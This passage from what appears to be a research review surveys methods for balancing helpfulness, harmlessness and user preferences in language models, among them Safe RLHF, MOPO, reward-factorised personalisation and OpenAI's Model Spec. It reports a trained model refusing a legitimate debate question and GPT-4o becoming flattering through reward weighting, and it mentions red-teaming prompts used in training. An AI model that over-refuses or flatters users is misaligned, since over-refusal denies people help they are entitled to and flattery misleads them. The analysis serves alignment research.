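They started from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and ran the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they collected new answers and rankings, trained new reward and cost models, then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. The average cost had to be at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the other two.

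Based on human judgments, Beaver-v3's Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to Beaver-v3 winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons. Annotators judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

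Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained with extreme weights did well on one goal but poorly on the other, and those trained with moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should do about as well as Safe RLHF, since the final multiplier is also a weight. The best value may have fallen between the seven they tested, or changing the weight as the model improves may help.

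Later work supports the idea that much of the task is finding the right value of the multiplier λ. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model frozen, generate several answers and pick the one with the highest reward minus λ times its harm score. Average harm under the best policy never rises as λ increases, so a binary search on sample prompts can find the smallest value that meets the limit. They call this value "a shadow price for harmfulness". In their tests, smaller values let harm exceed the limit, while larger ones reduced helpfulness more than the limit required. Safe RLHF still achieved the best trade-off of the methods they compared.

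### Floors learned from fixed data

Safe RLHF has to generate and score new answers throughout training. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, present MOPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons and needs no reward models. They doubt that users can make sense of preference weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even mean. A floor in MOPO is easier to interpret. A floor of 0.6 on harmlessness means that the model's answers should beat the comparison answers on harmlessness 60% of the time, on average. The full problem is

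maximise E[ p(y ≻ y′) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) subject to E[ q_k(y ≻ y′) ] ≥ b_k for every k

Here p is the probability that answer y beats answer y′ on the main objective, q_k is the corresponding probability for secondary objective k, and b_k is the floor. The number τ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

MOPO gives each answer in the data a training weight proportional to exp((p + Σ λ_k q_k)/τ), then trains the model to imitate the answers in those proportions. Suppose one answer wins 80% of comparisons on helpfulness (p = 0.8) and 20% on harmlessness (q = 0.2), and another wins 60% and 70%. With τ = 0.5 and the multiplier λ at 0, the first answer gets 1.5 times the weight of the second. If harmlessness drops below its floor and λ rises to 1, the second gets 1.8 times the weight of the first. Estimates from limited data can be too optimistic, so MOPO compares the floor with a pessimistic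 estimate that gives extra weight to answers that do badly on the objective.

However, the practical version weakens the floor. Agnihotri and colleagues found that nobody knows the right values for b in advance, so the algorithm periodically resets each floor to a fraction of the model's latest score. With a fraction of 0.9, a model scoring 0.60 gets a floor of 0.54. If its score falls to 0.54, the next floor is about 0.49. This guards against sudden losses but could allow a slow decline, which is a flaw in a safety limit.

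MOPO's reward-model scores with Llama-3.1-8B were 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.46 for harmlessness, compared with 0.41 and 0.47 for Rewards-in-Context and 0.40 and 0.42 for PARM. In a test with another model and humour as a third goal, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness and humour but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23).

Agnihotri and colleagues also tried limiting length by setting a minimum and maximum number of tokens and training for helpfulness within that range. The average length stayed within the range in every case. When short and complete answers conflict, a limit may suit many users better than a weight, since people do ask for things like "between 100 and 200 words".

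### Goals to trade and limits to keep

A system can use weights and limits together. The 2026 position paper *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* argues that pluralistic alignment, the attempt to serve people with different values, needs both. It separates objectives that people may trade off from constraints that should stay non-negotiable, and argues that training should prepare for both so that users can adjust the objectives without retraining. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) draws a similar line between "horizontal" trade-offs among legitimate goals and "vertical vetoes", where safety or the law overrides helpfulness altogether. On this view, developers should test whether a constraint holds under pressure rather than rely on a good average score.

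The restricted library of B and C is a small version of such a system. The operator sets the safety floor, and the user's weights determine which of the remaining policies is used. Companies that deploy chatbots do something similar when their own rules override a user's settings. This protection works only while users cannot access the policies the operator removed, and they often can when the model's parameters are public.

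Safe RLHF limits an average, so it is not a veto in this sense. In the example, requiring an average completeness of at least 0.5 no longer rules out A. The best solution is to answer with A three times out of seven and with B the other four, which raises average succinctness from 0.65 to 0.76. Completeness then averages exactly 0.5, even though three in seven answers score only 0.3.

When a safety limit applies to the average cost, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". For example, two answers with costs of −10 and +5 average −2.5, so they pass a limit of 0 even though the second is harmful. A stricter limit of −3 would reject this pair but still allow one with costs of −12 and +5. Peng and colleagues took a model whose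 average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training it further with the limit on average cost did not make it safer.

Peng and colleagues' remedy is to replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that very safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. The costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. With this change, the number of unsafe answers kept falling during training. But the limit holds exactly only if every answer is safe, which they concede may be impossible, and until then the multiplier in their formula can only increase.

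Limiting average harm isn't enough to prevent rare but severe harms, because one disastrous answer in ten thousand barely changes the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's scores would be no higher at any point, from the safest answers to the most harmful. But the actual constraint adds up the improvements and ignores any deterioration, so a model could satisfy it even if its worst answers got worse. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the worst answers more weight. The method's answers were less harmful than those of Safe RLHF, including on a separate safety benchmark, and its helpfulness was competitive.

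A model trained under a safety limit may also exceed that limit once training is finished. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee against this, and offers one that holds with high probability. Any such guarantee still applies only to the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models misclassified the safety of about 15% of answers.

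### Setting a limit the model can meet

Somebody also has to choose the limit. Dai and colleagues set theirs, 0 and −3, by hand, without input from users or the public. The right value depends on the setting, since a medical service may tolerate almost no harmful answers while a general assistant can accept more risk. Using a limit moves this judgement to the operator, but at least makes it explicit and easy to inspect.

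An operator may also choose a limit that no policy can meet. If the floor on completeness were 0.95, A, B and C would all miss it. The multiplier would keep rising, succinctness would count for less and less, and training would settle on C, with a completeness of 0.9. The procedure doesn't report this failure, so the operator has to measure the trained policy's completeness. Chittepu and colleagues assume in the theory behind their binary search that some policy stays strictly under the ceiling, and in practice they cap the multiplier.

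A ceiling on harm rarely has this problem, because a model can nearly always meet it by refusing to answer. Dai and colleagues knew that this could lead a model to refuse too often. Once a model is under their ceiling, the multiplier shrinks and training rewards extra caution less, whereas a large fixed weight would keep rewarding it. This works only if the cost model can distinguish a harmful answer from an answer on an uncomfortable subject. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some, and Dai and colleagues counted that as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused, although a student preparing for a debate would have had good reason to ask.

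Developers could also limit refusals, for example by capping the share of innocent questions that the model turns away. This limit might conflict with the safety limit, and the operator would then have to decide which one to relax.

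## Working out which balance a user wants

After an operator sets the limits, someone still has to pick a policy for each user from those that remain. Asking people for preference weights rarely works well, because they can't foresee what a setting will do. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, asks for weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and gets behaviour they did not intend. A small library like PALM's can provide presets, so people compare sample answers instead of numbers. Other systems try to infer the balance from a person's reactions, or from a few choices between pairs of answers.

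### An agent that apologises

In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) built an agent that learns a set of policies in training and then finds out which one its user prefers. The agent acts and watches the user's reaction. If the user is upset about something it has just done, it apologises and switches policy. In the apology, it names the harm, explains what caused it and promises a specific change.

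The test took place in a simulated living room, a small grid where a robot has to collect some rubbish and return home. The robot earns 50 points for finishing and loses 1 for each step. It also has two separate scores, losing 50 points on one if it leaves a table out of place and 50 on the other if it runs over the cat's tail. In both layouts of the room, it can't finish without doing one or the other, so the right policy depends on which the user minds more.

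The robot uses thresholds instead of preference weights. It takes the objectives in a fixed order (task, table, cat) and improves each score until it reaches that objective's threshold. Once it has met every threshold, it maximises the scores in the same order. Setting a threshold to the lowest possible score removes that objective's priority, because the robot always meets that threshold. Harland and colleagues trained the robot on all eight combinations of high and low thresholds. During testing, it learned nothing more about the room, and an apology changed only the thresholds.

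Of the four simulated users, one cared about the table, one about the cat, one about both and one about neither. Users became upset as soon as the robot did something they objected to, and the robot could detect their mood perfectly. It attributed the upset to whatever had just changed for the worse.

This worked well for the user who wanted the cat left undisturbed in the second layout. From six of the eight starting settings, the robot went from always disturbing the cat to never disturbing it, and it still finished the task nearly every time. For the user who wanted the table spared in the first layout, the robot spared it much more often, but from five of the starting settings it finished the task 60 or 70 percentage points less often. It had never learned the longer route that would have spared the table and finished the task, so it often repeated a pointless action until time ran out.

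For the user who minded both, the robot disturbed the cat and apologised in all 800 test episodes in the second layout. It identified the right cause 99% of the time, but the library contained no better policy to switch to. In the first layout, where the table and the cat are close together, it identified the right cause for this user only 40% of the time.

### Reading reactions outside the simulation

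Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, proposed but did not test extending the idea to real users. The system would start with a default policy, such as giving brief answers to spoken questions, and adjust it after each interaction using signals like facial expressions and tone of voice. It would also remember each person's settings. The proposal assumes that a model can detect a mismatch and attribute it to the right objective, and that the system can then find a policy that fits better.

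One suggested rule for changing the priority of objective i is

Δ_i = α_i · ζ · (observed_i − ideal_i) − τ_i

where ζ is the user's reaction on a standard scale, α_i sets the step size and τ_i is a threshold that holds back small changes. Suppose an answer scores 0.2 on succinctness when the ideal is 0.8, and the user reacts with −1. With α = 1 and τ = 0.1, the priority of succinctness rises by 0.5. The rule needs an ideal score for every objective, though, which is close to what the system is trying to find out.

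The system could then jump to the best-fitting policy or move step by step along the Pareto front. Small steps would seem steadier to the user but would take longer to correct a large error. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that, either way, the system adjusts only after something has gone wrong and bases the change on the previous interaction.

In text chats, even detecting a reaction is hard. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages in about a hundred real conversations with chatbots. Most messages late in a conversation contained some feedback, usually negative. But GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. They also found that training a model on answers rewritten to address users' complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

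### Estimating weights from a few choices

A choice between two answers is easier to interpret than a frown. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, which assumes that each person's taste is a mix of a few shared ones. From many people's choices, it learns J base rewards φ₁ to φ_J, and it describes user i with J coefficients:

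r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 · φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_iJ · φ_J(x, y)

As in an ordinary reward model, the probability that the user prefers answer y to answer y′ is σ( r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y′) ). For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and the system estimates only the coefficients. These don't have to sum to 1 and can be negative, so someone who dislikes long answers can have a negative coefficient on a reward for length. On one dataset, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement. The base rewards aren't named in advance, but GPT-4 labeled them based on the answers that scored highest and lowest on each, and one label was "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

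To keep the number of questions small, PReF asks about the pair of answers whose outcome it is least sure of. If d is the difference between the two answers on the base rewards, the uncertainty is proportional to

√( dᵀ H⁻¹ d ), with H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

The sum covers the pairs the user has already judged, p is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first answer of a pair, I is the identity matrix and β is a small constant. Suppose there are two base rewards, for length and formality, and β is 0.1. A user has judged four pairs that differed by 1 point in length only, and chose the longer answer in two of them. The value is 0.95 for another such pair and 3.16 for a pair that differs by 1 point in formality only, so PReF asks about formality next. In one of the paper's tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

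When language models simulated the users, PReF's answers beat the unadapted model's 77% of the time after 5 choices, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices to set their coefficients and 15 more to test the result. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. However, the researchers did not compare these answers with answers personalised for someone else, so some of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone would like.

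*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same model but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. These are preference weights in the usual sense, although the rewards they apply to have no names. LoRe doesn't choose its questions; the paper leaves that to future work. The table shows how often LoRe correctly predicted the choices of people outside its training data, compared with a single reward model for everyone.

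| Dataset | Choices known per new user | One reward model for all | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users with very different tastes) | 9 | 86.4% | **93.3%** |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | **66.7%** |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | **71.0%** |

The gain on Reddit summaries is small, even with 50 choices from each new user. The PRISM result is surprisingly good, since four choices between two answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user. Some of the improvement probably comes from better shared rewards. But LoRe's accuracy rose steadily with more choices from each person, so it was also learning something about individuals.

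A system with a small library needs even less information. With policies A, B and C from the earlier example, it only has to identify which of the three suits a user best, not the user's exact weight. If users always picked the policy with the higher weighted score, asking them to choose between A and B and then between B and C would be enough to identify the best one.

### How much people differ

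Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced PRISM, the dataset in the last row of the table, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Most people agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important (averages of 86 to 89, standard deviations of 14 to 16). They disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values (average of 54, standard deviation of 26).

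The same people then talked to 21 models and rated the answers. No model suited everyone, and even the one that US participants chose most often was chosen only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others. Vamplew and colleagues suggest using the importance ratings to build a utility function for each person. But the ratings correlated only weakly with the qualities people said had influenced their choices in conversations, so this function might predict their choices poorly. PRISM also provides little evidence about short and complete answers, because the models had instructions to stay within 50 words.

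In 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants returned for a follow-up, which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRISM-X*. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B, and another was a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt. The other two were versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the pooled choices of PRISM participants, and one of these also learned a short numerical code for each person.

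| Model | Share of first answers chosen as best | Rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned with a code for each person | **31.8%** | **+5.8** |

About three quarters of the gain in ratings came from training on everybody's pooled choices, and adapting to the individual added only 1.5 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through the subjects they raise. The prompted model did badly largely because its answers were shorter, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models than with these small ones.

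The experiment also casts doubt on results from simulated users, on which much of the evidence for PReF depends. GPT-4o simulated each participant using that person's profile. It ranked the four models in nearly the same order as people did overall, but predicted individuals' preferences poorly. After reading a participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants were not fully consistent either, ranking their highest-rated model first in only 69% of cases.

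### Choosing for a group

Sometimes one policy has to serve several people, such as a family sharing a device or everyone who uses a public service. The system needs a rule for combining their interests. If one policy is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben, and another is worth 0.65 to each, the first has the higher average but leaves Ben worse off. Vamplew and colleagues discuss two rules that researchers have used in place of a plain average. The *generalised Gini* rule sorts the values from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. The *Nash* rule multiplies the values for all n people and takes the nth root, so a very low value for anyone pulls the result down sharply.

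| Rule | Ann 0.9, Ben 0.5 | Both 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | **0.70** | 0.65 |
| Nash | **0.67** | 0.65 |
| Generalised Gini, with weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.63 | **0.65** |

The Gini rule picks the equal policy here because it puts two thirds of the weight on whoever is worse off. If that weight were below 0.625, it would pick the unequal one. Somebody therefore has to choose how much fairness counts, just as they would have to choose preference weights for a single user.

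The rules' choices also depend on how the system measures each person's benefit. If Ann's scale ran to 2, doubling all her values, the Gini rule would switch to the unequal policy, which would score 0.93 against 0.87 for the equal one. The Nash rule's choice would not change, which is its main advantage. But the Nash rule depends on where zero is. Subtracting 0.45 from every original value gives (0.45, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.2), and the Nash rule then selects the equal policy, which scores 0.20 against 0.15. This dependence is a serious drawback for language models because the zero point of a reward model is usually arbitrary.

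In practice, how much each person values a policy may depend on their own preference weights. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.8 on succinctness and Ben puts 0.2. Then A is worth 0.78 to Ann and 0.42 to Ben, C is worth 0.34 to Ann and 0.76 to Ben, and B is worth 0.65 to both. All three rules choose B. Averaging their values is equivalent to serving a single user with a weight of 0.5, so averaging needs no new method when people's preferences are weighted sums. The other two rules do need one, but a system with a policy library can apply any of the three rules when it runs, and choose again if someone joins or leaves.

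An average can also hide a loss to a minority. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues simulated different groups of 100 Americans choosing one model for everybody. All-white groups tended to choose models that scored better on average across the whole population than those chosen by representative groups, but non-white participants were worse off.

### Changing preferences and the pull of flattery

People's general wishes seem fairly stable. In the follow-up study, 92% of participants agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI two years earlier still reflected what they wanted. Their wishes probably vary more from one question to the next, but PReF gives each person the same coefficients every time. Harland and colleagues' 2024 proposal would take context into account, but the system would then need evidence about each context as well as each person.

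Inferring users' preferences from their behaviour is a poor substitute for asking them. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model people spoke to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched people's stated favourite in only 30% to 39% of cases, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Participants also rated methods that ask them directly as more acceptable (74 out of 100) than methods that infer their preferences (53). Reading physiological responses was among the least acceptable methods, which suggests that users may also object to systems that watch their faces.

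A larger danger is that a good answer can displease people. The simulated users in the living room were upset only when the robot did something they minded, but a real user may be upset because a chatbot corrected them. An agent that treats displeasure as evidence of its error would apologise and switch to a more agreeable policy. Praise can also mislead the agent, since users in the chat logs that Liu and colleagues studied tended to praise models for going along with inappropriate requests.

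The PRISM follow-up measured this effect. Both fine-tuned models were half a point more sycophantic than the others on a 10-point scale. People's ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, even after adjusting for length and other traits. A more sycophantic message from either side also made the next reply slightly more sycophantic. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT because it was excessively flattering.

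A system could reduce the risk by letting users' reactions change only qualities such as length and tone, while keeping accuracy above a fixed minimum. That requires a reward model that can distinguish users who dislike the tone of a correction from those who dislike being corrected.

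## Balancing goals in deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots for millions of people face the same conflicts between goals as the research systems described above, but publish much less about how they handle them. Meta published an exact rule for handling these conflicts in one early model. OpenAI has described in words how a change to its rewards made ChatGPT flatter people, and publishes the principles it wants its models to follow. None of these documents mentions a policy library or merged experts.

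### Switching between two reward models

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots with up to 70 billion parameters, using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that these goals sometimes conflict, which can make it hard for a single reward model to score both well. The separation helped more with helpfulness than with safety. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model matched annotators' preferences 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model matched them 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

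Meta did not add the two scores with weights. Its rule chose one of them for each response:

R(x, y) = R_safety(x, y), if x is tagged as a safety prompt or R_safety(x, y) < 0.15

R(x, y) = R_help(x, y), otherwise

Both scores run from 0 to 1. If a response to an ordinary prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, its reward is 0.9. If its safety score were 0.1, its reward would be 0.1, however helpful it was. With a weighted sum, extra helpfulness could make up for the lower safety score. The rule also applies to each response separately, so very safe answers can't offset harmful ones, as they could under a limit on average safety. Before training on the chosen score, Meta standardized it and subtracted a KL penalty.

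The rule depended on the accuracy of the safety model and the tags. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If an unsafe response to an untagged prompt scored above the threshold, it was rewarded only for helpfulness.

Helpfulness did not count on tagged prompts, so a refusal with a safety score of 0.95 would rank above a useful, acceptable answer with a score of 0.90. Meta may have reduced this problem by making helpfulness comparisons 10% of the safety model's training data, which improved the model's accuracy when both responses were safe.

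### The reward that made ChatGPT more flattering

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and says that the choice of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the result. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

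Changing the weights on rewards can make a chatbot favor flattery even when the primary reward is sound. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward but 2 points lower on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 for the primary reward and 0.2 for user ratings, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Developers can cause this reversal by adding a new reward, even if they leave the primary reward itself unchanged, because the addition reduces the primary reward's share of the total.

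The explanation is plausible but provisional. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings and on which answers people prefer, so they could easily share the new reward's bias. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Its launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. A separate score for flattery might have revealed the problem even if nobody knew how much weight to give it.

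The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

OpenAI did not disclose how many signals it used, what the primary signal measures, or the weights and formula used to combine them. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of the change came from user ratings, or whether a smaller weight on them would have been enough.

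### Settings for tone, length and effort

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". On December 19, 2025, it announced new settings for ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Each setting is a menu with the options "more", "default" and "less". The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* would have preferred sliders.

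None of the four settings controls length directly. Users who want shorter answers can choose a base style such as "efficient", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports, or ask for them in their own words. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* states that turning down warmth or enthusiasm should not change an answer's length or completeness.

The page's examples show how hard that is. Its warmer and cooler answers to a question about job interviews are both 26 words long, but only the cooler one includes advice to research the company and confirm the logistics. The warmer one uses some of its words for encouragement instead. OpenAI may have written these short examples by hand, so they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in practice.

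The help page doesn't explain how the settings work. It says only that ChatGPT "will try to follow that style", and that the settings work alongside the chosen personality, custom instructions and saved memories. The Decoder reports that the settings are probably an extension of custom instructions, which let users describe in words how they want ChatGPT to respond. In that case, each menu would just add text to the prompt.

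Developers who build on these models have other controls. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave them one setting for the length of an answer, called verbosity, and another for how much the model reasons before answering. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3, both released later that year, had comparable settings for effort or thinking. OpenAI has explained how this works in its open-weight gpt-oss models, which it trained to respond to three reasoning levels named in the system prompt. This resembles a conditioned policy, except that the input is a level of effort instead of a set of preference weights. The other settings may work differently.

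A setting written into the prompt also has to last for the whole conversation. Early versions of Llama 2-Chat tended to stop following an instruction after a few turns, and *Llama 2* gives "respond succinctly" as an example of one that should persist. Meta attached such an instruction to every user message and had the model write replies. It then removed the instruction from all but the first message and trained the model to produce the same final reply, so the model learned to keep following an instruction given only once.

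### Balancing by written principles

Developers can also describe the right balance in words and train the model to apply it. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked for succinct answers in general, longer ones for complicated topics and step-by-step advice, and shorter ones for chat and simple factual questions.

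In the guidance's examples, a question about the capital of France should get one sentence, without a preamble on French culture. A question about the number of piano tuners in Chicago should get an estimate followed by the assumptions behind it. Omitting the explanation counted as a violation, while giving all the working before the estimate was a minor fault. The right length therefore depends on the question, and users don't have to set a number.

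A year later, OpenAI replaced most of its detailed style guidance with a general aim of adapting to what people prefer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values that should guide this judgement:

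| Value | What OpenAI asks of the model |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety boundaries and consider foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
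| Care | Attend to the people affected, follow social and professional norms, and do reliable work |

OpenAI calls the first of its values the foundation but gives none of them a numerical weight. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most other rules are defaults that developers and users can change. This is like a policy library from which the operator has removed the unsafe policies, except that the model must infer the limits and the user's wishes from text.

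The new version also says the model may use past conversations and memories to infer users' preferences. By default, though, it should approach questions objectively and not take a side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it. A user who wants a one-sided answer has to ask for one. This rule distinguishes adapting to a user's taste from flattering them, though the model still has to recognise which it is doing.

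*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how far a model should use its own judgement. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is a user about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it, but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

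Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what to do in hard cases. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how OpenAI balances its goals. The chain of command helps when a developer and a user want different things, but it doesn't determine how much detail to leave out when one user wants an answer that is both brief and complete.

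A model also has to learn the written balance in training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and says it is exploring new ways to teach the values but hasn't yet reported results. In its account of the GPT-4o update, agreement with the Spec was one of several considerations behind the reward signals, so the written principles may themselves have been taught through a weighted mix of rewards. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow such documents, cites that update as an example of the gap between a document and a model's behavior, since the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy.

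### Changing one quality by asking

The simplest alternative to the trained methods is to tell an ordinary chatbot what to change. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested how precisely models respond to such requests. They asked models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot summaries, and measured length, reading difficulty, formality and variety of vocabulary before and after. They calculated the scores with fixed formulas, so no reward model or AI judge could distort them.

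Each of the 2,048 requests named three of the four qualities, for example asking for text that was slightly longer and much less formal. The fourth was supposed to stay the same. Chang and colleagues included unusual combinations because tests based on real chats contain many requests for "more formal and longer" but few for "more formal but shorter".

Each quality is scaled from 0 to 1, and three scores measure how well the model meets a request. *Steering error* is the distance between the requested text and the actual text. *Miscalibration* is how far the model overshot or undershot the request, relative to the size of the requested change. *Orthogonality* measures side effects as a share of the total change.

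Suppose a user wants to reduce length by 0.4 and keep formality the same, and the model reduces length by 0.3 but raises formality by 0.3. Then

steering error = √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32

miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

orthogonality = 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.71

Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had the fewest side effects, with a median orthogonality of 0.718. As in the example, the unwanted change was typically about as large as the wanted one. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking the target levels at random. GPT-4.1 had a slightly lower steering error, at 0.429. Larger and newer models were more accurate in the size of their changes but had nearly as many side effects as the others. The models tested also included earlier GPT versions, Qwen3 and smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. All the models came out before mid-2025, so current ones may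 do better.

Some side effects followed patterns common in ordinary writing. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. A request for a short but complete answer may cause a similar problem, since thorough answers are usually long, but Chang and colleagues did not measure completeness.

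With Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific instructions on how to change each quality, and dropping the instruction to change nothing else, cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe with every prompt tested. Generating four rewrites and keeping the one closest to the request lowered this small model's steering error to 0.404, below that of a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The model could therefore produce better rewrites but rarely did so on the first try. Beyond four, each doubling of the number of rewrites reduced the error by at most 0.031.

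Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. The resulting conditioned policy takes its target from an ordinary sentence. This experiment used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed only one of them. The table shows averages over 1,024 test requests, and lower is better.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
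|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, no training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained only to make the requested change | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | **0.025** |
| Trained on both | **0.119** | **0.294** | 0.160 |

Training on both goals cut the steering error by 60%, to well below the error of the best of 128 attempts. It did not reduce side effects, but the original model's side-effect score was low partly because it returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which the trained model never did. Returning the text unchanged avoids side effects without making the requested change.

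After training on single changes alone, the model had slightly smaller side effects, measured as orthogonality, on requests that moved difficulty and formality in opposite directions. The score fell from 0.330 to 0.317. On the easier requests, which moved both in the same direction, it rose from 0.216 to 0.322. That rise explains most of the drop in the gap between the two kinds of request, from 0.114 to 0.005.

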